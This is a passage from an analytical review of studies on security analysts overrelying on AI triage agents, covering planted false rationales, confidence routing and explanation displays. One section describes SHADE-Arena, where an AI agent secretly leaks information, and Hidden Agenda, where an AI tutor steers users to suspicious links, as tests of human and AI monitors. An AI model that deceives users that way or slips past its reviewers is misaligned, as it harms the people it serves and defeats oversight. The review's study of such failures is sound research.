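The 95% figure could still change how much evidence an analyst wanted before overruling the agent. Under the trial's four-to-one scoring, answering "malicious" gave the higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. One email in five in the whole queue was malicious, so even slight evidence could justify that answer. Among the emails the agent had cleared, the odds of an attack were 1 to 19. Raising them to 1 to 4, or 20%, takes evidence that is 4.75 times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones. An analyst who used the 95% figure perfectly would therefore have demanded stronger evidence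 and missed more of the wrongly cleared attacks.

The results fit this account. On emails that the agent had cleared, the Aware group missed more attacks but also raised far fewer false alarms, 14% against 35%. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give one of the answers:

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

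Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the cleared emails, d′ is about 1.34 in the Control group and 1.18 in the Aware group, a small difference for a trial with one planted miss per analyst. The agent's reassurance seems mainly to have made analysts less willing to answer "malicious", and there is little sign that it made them worse at recognising phishing.

The trial can't show which part of the display had this effect, because the Aware group saw the verdict, the rationale and the accuracy figure together. Analysts might have been just as reluctant after seeing only the words "not malicious". The order of the emails may also have contributed. The cleared emails came last for the Aware group, when people may have been tired or in a hurry, but were spread throughout the queue for the Control group. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group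 but without verdicts, so its miss rate would help show whether the order mattered. Bono does not report that rate.

It is also unclear whether the agent's real errors would mislead more or fewer people than the planted ones. The planted errors used emails that the agent had classified correctly, which were perhaps easier than the ones it gets wrong. But Bono removed obvious contradictions from the false rationales, and the agent's own wrong rationales might contain some.

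### The case for closing benign verdicts unseen

Bono concludes from the 46% that it is better to let the agent close the emails it calls harmless. If analysts tend to agree with the agent about these emails, having them read each one takes time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already closes them automatically. Microsoft says harmless emails make up more than 90% of reports in most organisations, so nobody on the security team reads most reports.

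To see what this does to protection, take 100 malicious emails and an agent that catches 80% of them. The agent closes 20 without review. Analysts read the other 80 and confirm 88% of them, or about 70:

0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

The Control group, which had no AI, caught 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 points, which is not statistically significant, and infers that AI raised productivity without reducing protection. But the p-value of 0.497 implies a range from about 15 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial was too small to rule out a serious loss.

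The agent had flagged ten of the 30 attacks that got through, but the analysts released them. The agent alone would have caught 80 attacks, but the analysts raised precision from 80% to 88%. A simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) has the same tradeoff. When simulated analysts, who recognise 90% of attacks, review every alert instead of a small share, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7% and the detection rate falls from 97.1% to 88.5%.

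The weak point in Bono's argument is the claim that reading the cleared emails would add little. The Aware group caught 54% of the wrongly cleared attacks. At that rate, analysts who read everything would catch about 11 of the 20 attacks that the agent missed, and total recall would rise from 0.70 to 0.81. Whether this is worth the extra reading depends on how much harm a missed attack does. The table applies the trial's error rates to the 20 emails that the agent cleared in each queue.

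| Treatment of the 20 cleared emails | Harmless emails cleared, of 19 | Attacks caught, of 1 | Score if an attack is worth 4 | Score if an attack is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unseen | 19.0 | 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Read them with the agent's verdict | 16.3 | 0.54 | 18.5 | 27.1 |
| Read them without AI | 12.4 | 0.83 | 15.7 | 29.0 |

Under the trial's own scoring, closing the emails without reading them is slightly better than having an analyst read them with the verdict. Reading them with the verdict scores higher once an attack is worth more than about five. Above about 14, hiding the verdict from the analyst would be better.

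These scores leave out the time spent reading. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the usual rule for weighing the two kinds of error. A team should escalate a case when its calibrated probability of being an attack is at least

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/11, or about 9%. A cleared email in the trial had a 5% chance of being malicious, so reading it is justified only if missing an attack is at least 19 times as bad as reading a harmless email. At 1.8 minutes per email, a missed attack would have to be at least as bad as losing 34 minutes. But the rule assumes that reading a malicious email always reveals the attack. Since the Aware group caught only 54% of attacks, the figure rises to about an hour.

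Attacks are rarer in practice than in the trial's queues. If 12% of reported emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, about 2.7% of the emails it clears are attacks. Reviewing the cleared emails then takes about two hours of reading for each attack caught and produces about nine false alarms. If each false alarm took another half hour to resolve, the total would be between six and seven hours per attack caught.

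A team should therefore close the emails unseen only if a missed phishing email does less harm than that on average. One stolen administrator's password can easily cause weeks of work. Many missed emails do no harm, though, partly because the employees who reported them were already suspicious. Bono's trial has no data on this harm, so it can't settle whether closing emails unseen is the best policy.

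A separate probability for each email would let teams review only the cleared emails the agent was least sure about, rather than all or none of them. Suppose an agent clears 880 of 1,000 emails, 24 of them wrongly, and 12 of those 24 are among the 88 it was least sure about. Reading only the 88 would take about two and a half hours and catch six or seven of the 12 attacks, or one every 24 minutes. The trial did not test this kind of selective review.

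Whether it is worth reading an agent's dismissals also depends on how good the agent is. The best system that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed 1,017 alerts, of which 7 (0.7%) were attacks, compared with 18% of all alerts. It also always retrieved at least some records before dismissing an attack. Reading such a system's dismissals would usually waste time, unless a missed attack was very expensive.

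Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. This is little reason to doubt the 46%, since that result is unflattering to the company. The affiliation matters more for the interpretation, because the paper treats the analysts' failure to catch the agent's mistakes as support for the way the product already works. The trial covered only emails, so its error rates may not apply to the identity and cloud alerts that Microsoft has since added in preview.

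### A comparison of explanation styles

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of display, whereas Bono's trial tested one. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They used a prototype dashboard to classify 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of display, as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive.

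One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave a rationale of two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual style, showed what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Some counterfactual displays had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar with a rationale that the analyst could open beneath it.

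| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

This result is much more encouraging than Bono's. It suggests that a probability alone is the least useful display and that adding a rationale raises accuracy by 17 points. Counterfactuals could plausibly help because they let an analyst test a recommendation by changing the input.

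But the study is weak evidence. Each style's accuracy is based on 96 answers, four from each participant, so one more right answer raises a participant's score for that style by 25 percentage points. With so few alerts, chance alone would make the scores vary a lot. The paper's test compares the differences between styles with the leftover variation among participants, and the reported ratio is 18.42. With the amount of variation expected from chance, the same averages would give a ratio of about 3, which is barely significant. The higher value is possible if nearly everyone got the same alerts right and the same ones wrong. In that case the results depend heavily on which alerts were shown with which style, and Rajhans describes rotating the order of the styles but not rotating the alerts among them.

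The study also lacks the comparisons that matter most for reliance. No group worked without an explanation, so the study can't show that any of the four styles is better than none. It doesn't report separately how people did when the AI was wrong. Rajhans calls the hybrid's changed answers "justified" reversals, but the measure counts every changed answer, including those that went from right to wrong. The "trust calibration" score, also highest for the hybrid, comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. It measures how much people trusted the system, but not whether that trust was warranted.

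Rajhans noticed signs of overreliance. Participants read the rationales quickly, and the less experienced ones sometimes accepted them uncritically. When shown only the confidence bar, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. These observations fit Bono's results, though Rajhans's participants spent less than 22 seconds on an alert, while Bono's analysts spent about two minutes on each email. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, another security company, describes the resulting design guidelines as preliminary.

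### ContextBuddy and the benefit of showing less

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried an assistant that selects which information about an alert is worth looking at, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, and hides the rest. It learned to do this by imitating simulated analysts. It also shows SHAP values as evidence for and against each possible type of attack, but does not recommend a verdict.

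Thirteen people took part in the user study, and 12 of them had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts under each of three conditions. In the baseline they saw all the information. In the "one-time" condition they saw only the information ContextBuddy had selected. In the "iterative" condition they started with that selection and could bring back the rest.

| | All information | One-time help | Iterative help |
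|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Average confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |

One-time help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points and cut the time taken by about a quarter. It also brought people's confidence close to their accuracy. In the baseline, they were about 80% confident but only 65% accurate, while with one-time help both figures were around 85%.

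In absolute numbers, though, this is 45 right answers out of 52 instead of 34. Seven of the 11 extra right answers were on false alarms where the AI had low confidence, which nobody classified correctly in the baseline. ContextBuddy alone got only one of its three such alerts right, so a single alert may account for much of the improvement.

The baseline already included SHAP explanations, and participants reported using them heavily there too. The study therefore compares a short explanation with a long one. The short one seems to have been better for beginners. Their gain disappeared in the iterative condition, where they could look at everything again, and they caught only 62% of the hard-to-detect attacks instead of 92%. Participants said the two views sometimes pointed to different answers and they didn't know which to believe.

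The iterative condition always came last and used different alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts could also explain the drop. Singh and colleagues suggest that experts might make better use of the extra information, but they have not yet tested this with working analysts.

ContextBuddy's result is compatible with Bono's because the two studies tested different things. An assistant that only selects evidence doesn't give the analyst a verdict to accept too readily. It can still mislead by leaving out important evidence, such as the absence of failed logins in the mail login case. Singh and colleagues didn't plant misleading selections, so their study can't show how often people would notice them.

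### Trials that measured help but not reliance

Most other trials report that AI makes analysts faster and more accurate. In 2024, Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave people four tasks, including summarising an incident and analysing a script. Their paper, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, reports large improvements in speed and accuracy.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Those with the product were 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. The press release also describes them as 22% and 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% with the product against 86% without it, and 85% against 81%. These are relative improvements of only about 13%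 and 5%, so the press release must use another measure or contain a mistake. Dropzone AI supports the project, though the Alliance states that the company has no influence on the research.

This trial can't rule out overreliance either. The task was to validate a malicious finding, so a person who always agreed with a correct AI would have done very well. Testing for overreliance requires giving people some wrong advice, and neither account mentions any. Virtualization Review reports that both groups were about equally confident in their answers and takes this as a sign that people weren't relying on the AI too much, but people can follow wrong advice without feeling more confident.

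A study at Google found more mixed results for written work. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested AI-written summaries with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that people wrote with the AI's help could save effort and were easier to read.

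It is unclear whether beginners or experts benefit more. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks, probably because junior staff spend more of their time on reported emails. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite from a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. That comparison was not randomised, and solving hacking puzzles is quite different from triage.

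Chowdhury and Tanvir studied the question closest to Bono's, whether a better display of confidence would reduce missed attacks, but they simulated the analysts. They assumed that analysts who see a raw confidence escalate only above 0.7, and that analysts who see a calibrated probability with a recommendation based on costs escalate above 0.09. The simulated analysts missed many more attacks with the raw display, which was almost inevitable with thresholds so far apart. The paper includes a plan for testing the displays with real participants.

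## Experiments with people checking AI answers outside security

Microsoft's trial couldn't show whether the verdict, the rationale or the accuracy figure made analysts miss attacks. Experiments outside security separate these effects better. One group sees only the AI's answer, another sees the answer with a probability or a rationale, and a third sees only the evidence the AI found. Researchers can then compare how often each group is right when the AI is wrong.

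These experiments differ from security work, so the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and were not working analysts. In most of the experiments the AI was wrong in at least a fifth of the cases, whereas a good triage agent's dismissals may be wrong less than 1% of the time. People who rarely see an error probably check less. The studies also count both kinds of mistake equally, although in security a missed attack usually does much more harm than a false alarm.

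### Routing by confidence in a fact-checking task

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared people with an AI at judging whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained raters had supplied the reference answers. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

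The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People working without AI were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Routing by confidence (using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest) raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

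The size of the gain follows from simple arithmetic:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here 14.6% of the sentences went to people, who were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on them, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Routing helped even though the AI was better than people overall. It needs a confidence score that is low where the AI is less accurate, and people who do better than the AI on those cases.

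Routing can't correct mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI's accuracy implies about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125 or so were above the confidence threshold, so the AI's verdict stood. In alert triage, errors like these would include attacks that the model confidently dismissed. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. But routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

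According to Jain and colleagues' summary, an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people find it harder to add value when the AI is the better one. Routing partly avoids this problem by asking people only about cases where the AI is weak.

### Which kinds of help misled people

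The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with sentences on which its confidence was low. They assigned separate groups, averaging 72 people, to work with no help or with one of nine displays of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for most of the displays. Where the study gives no percentage, the table describes the change from working without help.

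| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | Lower, but perhaps by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
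| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The study does not state the 45%, but it follows approximately from the other figures in its row.)

The full explanation with a verdict raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on only 60% of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If both effects held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, the explanation would raise average accuracy by about 13 points, and reporting only the average would hide the overreliance.

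Search results with quotations were the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy, and they did so without lowering it when the AI was wrong. The AI's quotations can be accurate and relevant even if it draws the wrong conclusion from them. But the evidence for the overall improvement is modest (p = 0.023). With nine displays, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong even if none had an effect. The evidence that showing quotations, reasoning and a verdict together does harm is much stronger (p < 0.001).

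The results for confidence are particularly relevant to security displays. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict and confidence had about 30% lower odds of answering correctly than unassisted people. The display showed the confidence, which was fairly well calibrated, in both words and numbers, such as "low (65%)". Confidence was low for all 280 sentences, so people were accurately warned that the AI was unsure, but they still followed it too often. It is less clear whether adding the confidence made the verdict more harmful, because a wrong verdict alone also lowered accuracy, perhaps by almost as much.

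People took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it, and longest with search results alone. Adding evidence to alerts may therefore improve checking, but it won't necessarily shorten the alert queue.

### How the benefit faded with practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the condition in which people saw search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these votes brought total accuracy to 91.3%. That is two percentage points better than routing to people without help, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the unassisted ratings came from the first round, while some participants in the new round had practice from taking part before.

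A third round compared groups recruited at the same time from this more experienced pool. The table shows total accuracy when each group's majority vote decided the low-confidence sentences.

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Total accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People without help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| People with quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
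| People with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Practice had raised people's unaided individual accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still beat the AI alone by more than two points, but the advantage of quotations had shrunk from two points to 0.2. The fullest display now measurably lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The 91.3% therefore probably reflects both the evidence and the practice. The third round is more relevant to a security team, whose analysts do the same kind of work every day. Its results suggest that routing could remain useful to experienced reviewers after they have stopped benefiting from help, and that a display harmless to beginners can make experienced reviewers perform worse.

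### A much smaller gain on varied tasks

Rishub Jain led a second study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether these results extend to other tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered scientific knowledge, facts that require a web search, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 people answered without help.

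The researchers left out one source of questions because the AI got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and measured the results on the other 952. Accuracy was 68.9% for the AI alone and 69.3% with the best of three routing rules. This gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, is too small to distinguish from zero, since a study of this size would detect a real effect that small only about 5% of the time.

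| | Fact-checking study | Study of varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

Most of the difference comes from the low-confidence rows. In the fact-checking study, people did better than the AI on cases where it was unsure. On the varied tasks they did slightly worse, because many of the questions that were hard for the AI were hard for everybody. Almost anyone can look up whether a sentence about strawberries is true, but few people can answer a graduate-level physics question. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

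The two studies found similar gains on similar tasks. FACTS Search, one of the nine sources, consists of factual questions that people can answer by searching the web. Routing raised accuracy on it from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost the same gain as in the fact-checking study, although this was only three more right answers out of 180. The fourth extra right answer came from the graduate-level science questions, and accuracy did not improve on the other sources.

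Xu and colleagues also blame the confidence scores, which they describe as similar for right and wrong answers. This is too strong as a general description, because the calibrated confidence contained some information. Its Brier score was 0.174, better than the 0.214 that stating 68.9% for every question would have given. Part of that information may only have been about which source a question came from.

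On the deception tasks, however, confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Across 306 transcripts, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was about 50%, no better than chance, for every confidence measure tested. No recalibration can fix this, so routing by confidence would send people a more or less random selection of cases.

The deception tasks are the closest to security work. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary job such as organising emails and may also secretly do something harmful, such as leaking information. The reviewer has to say whether its behaviour is suspicious. GPT-5-mini was right on 57.8% of the test transcripts and people on 42.2%. Both did worse than a reviewer who always answered "suspicious", who would have been right about 67% of the time because about two thirds of the transcripts in the collection were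 deceptive. In another task, Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get the user to do something like click a suspicious link. People scored 83.3% and the AI reviewer 81.7%, a difference of one transcript.

The researchers read through the disagreements and found that people were better at noticing social engineering (manipulating a person into doing something unsafe), while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. A team could perhaps choose which cases to send to people by type of attack rather than by confidence. The researchers did not test such a rule, and the pattern comes from a limited number of transcripts.

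### Suggested answers and divided questions

The same study tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

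Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions did no worse than unassisted people, which is the comparison the fact-checking study used as its test. The suggestions did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes, but the result doesn't show that they caused new ones. Better evidence of a problem is that people tended to settle on the first of the two suggestions and discount the second, even when the second was right.

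In the other kind of help, the AI divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and asked people about those where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers. This seemed to help with web searches and long texts, but the final answers were wrong for all 17 deception transcripts in the test. The smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The samples are tiny, but a triage system could easily make the same mistake. An agent might divide an alert into questions about the machine, the account and the program, and get good answers to all of them, without anyone considering whether the combination looks like an attack.

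### Reasons people cannot check

The participants in both studies could look things up. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect people who cannot check the answer. They gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants, in five groups of 25, each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

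One group saw only the answer from the model, DeepSeek R1. A second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was right, which a different model had written afterwards. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer.

The last column of the table gives d′, which here measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The paper does not report d′, but it can be calculated from the two percentages.

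| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they distinguished the two about as well as people who saw arguments for and against. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. The figures for traces don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and one-sided explanations both made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell the difference.

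People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, 7 points less than the group that saw only the answer. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, that difference is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The increase of nearly 15 points in right answers accepted with a trace is about 2.2 standard errors, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because each person gave several of the judgements. The study is best treated as a small test that found explanations somewhat useful but could not rank them reliably.

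It also gives a reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them. People rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for the actual trace. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanation had not produced the answer and had only been told to defend it. A security analyst could likewise find a rationale helpful even if it has no connection to how the model reached its verdict.

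When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although half the answers were wrong. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and their judgements were more often correct (67% against 56%). A confusing trace may therefore be a useful sign that something is wrong, and a summary that tidies it up could remove that sign.

In the fact-checking study, people who saw one full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate judged it no more accurately than without help. They may have ignored the two cases, which were twice as long as any other display. They could also search the web, while the students had little to go on except the arguments. If these explanations are right, opposing arguments would help an analyst most when the arguments are short and the evidence is hard to get, but neither study tested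 this.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, perhaps without realizing it, whether to check an AI's answer by comparing the effort of checking with what they stand to gain. On this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone, which would explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance.

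One study had people solve mazes with an AI that suggested which of four exits was the real one and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route did not change overreliance on the AI for small mazes, which people can solve at a glance. It clearly reduced overreliance for the largest mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve alone. The researchers' theory had also led them to predict a reduction for medium mazes, but they did not find one. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a correct answer paid more.

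In effect, people make the same comparison as a team deciding which dismissed alerts to review, but they use their own estimate of the chance of an error. Suppose a dismissed alert has a 5% chance of being an attack, missing the attack would cause 60 minutes of extra work, and a check always finds the mistake. Checking then saves an average of 3 minutes of later work. An analyst who needs 5 minutes to search the logs will reasonably accept the dismissal, but one who can open the relevant records in 1 minute will check. If a persuasive rationale leads the second analyst to believe the chance of an error is only 1%, checking seems to save only 0.6 minutes, so they accept the dismissal too.

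An explanation can therefore make checking easier, but it can also make checking seem less necessary. This fits much of the evidence from the fact-checking study. Quotations made checking easier without giving people a conclusion to accept, while a verdict with a confidence gave them a conclusion and nothing to check it with. Adding a verdict and reasoning to the quotations left checking just as easy, but people evidently found the conclusion persuasive. Experienced people may have stopped benefiting from quotations because they could already check easily without them, just as people can check a small maze without a drawn route.

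Jain and colleagues offered some people double pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. People without AI help became somewhat better at the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict relied on wrong verdicts as much as before. If overreliance were only a way of saving effort, the money should have reduced it, as it did with the mazes. Some people had probably read the reasoning carefully and believed it. In that case, paying analysts more or telling them to be careful will not help much.

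Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer correct. A rationale is almost as easy to check if it cites a link to an unfamiliar domain, but not if it cites missing log entries or an overall pattern. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results therefore give little reason to expect the second kind of rationale to reduce overreliance.

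### When the reviewer is another AI

Some systems use a second AI to review the first, and detailed explanations can affect an AI reviewer differently from a human one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the LAMP team) had five models review restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the evidence needed to spot the mistake. The researchers varied how thorough a check the accompanying trace described, and collected 4,551 judgements.

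The models caught at least 99% of the mistakes at every level of trace detail. But three of them rejected correct recommendations more often as the trace became more detailed. In the worst case, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations without a trace and 96% with the most detailed one. Its stated confidence was about 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and about 95 when it correctly accepted one, so routing by confidence would not have caught the wrong rejections. The rejection rates of two Claude models changed much less, by 8 and 11 points, which could be chance.

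Many of the wrong rejections happened because the model could not match each review to its restaurant. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut Qwen's rate of wrong rejections at the most elaborate level from 96% to 65%. In alert triage, the equivalent would be labelling every log record with its machine and account. Another precaution is to show the reviewing agent only the evidence, without the first agent's reasoning, as Tsegai and colleagues did in the triage system that corrected the mail login verdict.

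## Surveys, interviews and observation of security teams

Experiments show how people respond to explanations that researchers have designed, while surveys, interviews and field observation show which explanations analysts ask for, how they use them on an ordinary shift and how much they say they trust them. These three methods usually can't show whether explanations improve decisions, because nobody compares the analysts' answers with known right ones or with what the same analysts would have decided without help.

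In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov noted that many studies had proposed explanations as a way to overcome analysts' distrust of machine learning, but few had examined how much explanations help. They interviewed analysts about SHAP and LIME. Larger studies have since covered explanations more broadly.

### What analysts ask for

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, collected 248 survey responses from people with at least a year's experience in a security operations centre. They also interviewed 24 people: nine who sort alerts, eleven who respond to incidents, and four senior analysts or threat hunters.

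For triage, analysts wanted the main indicators, such as the domain an email came from, and a recommended next step. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. Analysts rarely mentioned using graphs of feature scores, which SHAP and LIME typically produce, or the field showing each prediction's uncertainty. They also wanted related alerts combined into one description of the incident, for example a phishing email followed by an account gaining new privileges.

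One manager wanted to know how a model had arrived at a confidence of 92%, including which logs or past incidents supported it. A display could partly address this with a calibration record showing, for instance, that 460 of the last 500 alerts with similar scores had turned out to be phishing.

The abstract reports that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence, but the paper gives little support for this. The closest remark comes from an analyst who thought that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn when to rely on it. The paper includes no survey figure for how many people would accept lower accuracy in return for a better explanation. If the finding is right, it is concerning, because the false rationales in Microsoft's phishing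 trial were also meant to seem relevant and backed by evidence.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They drew it by rating interview statements for trust and level of detail, so the curve describes what analysts said about trust. The paper briefly describes a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, but it doesn't give the number of participants. The pilot also counted trust as accurate when it matched the model's confidence, so an analyst who believed an overconfident model would score well.

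### What practitioners worry about

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or heads of security, and three tested defences by attacking them. All had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

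Participants rated five risks: hallucination (a model making up false information), bias, performance that worsens over time, leaks of sensitive data, and overreliance. They rated overreliance highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. They attributed overreliance to time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and habit. One manager described how people skip a review because the model has worked well so far, then skip another, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

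A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The real number may be higher, because people tend to understate behaviour that looks careless.

Most participants insisted that a person review a language model's output before it takes effect. Many had doubts about these models but were willing to adopt them because they felt that competition left them little choice. Nearly all mentioned having the model look up relevant documents before answering as a safeguard, but only one reported doing this.

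Participants disagreed about explanations. Many wanted reasoning and sources so that they could check a verdict, but one engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers. Some thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, but others considered the tool most useful to juniors.

The researchers chose the five risks, and discussing them may have made all five seem more serious, but that doesn't easily explain why overreliance ranked above hallucination. The ranking shows only what practitioners fear. The study did not measure how often overreliance happens.

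### How well analysts explain their own decisions

Human review is also supposed to supply reasons that a colleague or customer can follow. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts and six actual alarms from the analysts' own European centre. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI. They decided whether each alarm was real or false and wrote down why.

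| Alarm | Right verdicts, of 12 | Right verdicts with a correct explanation, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
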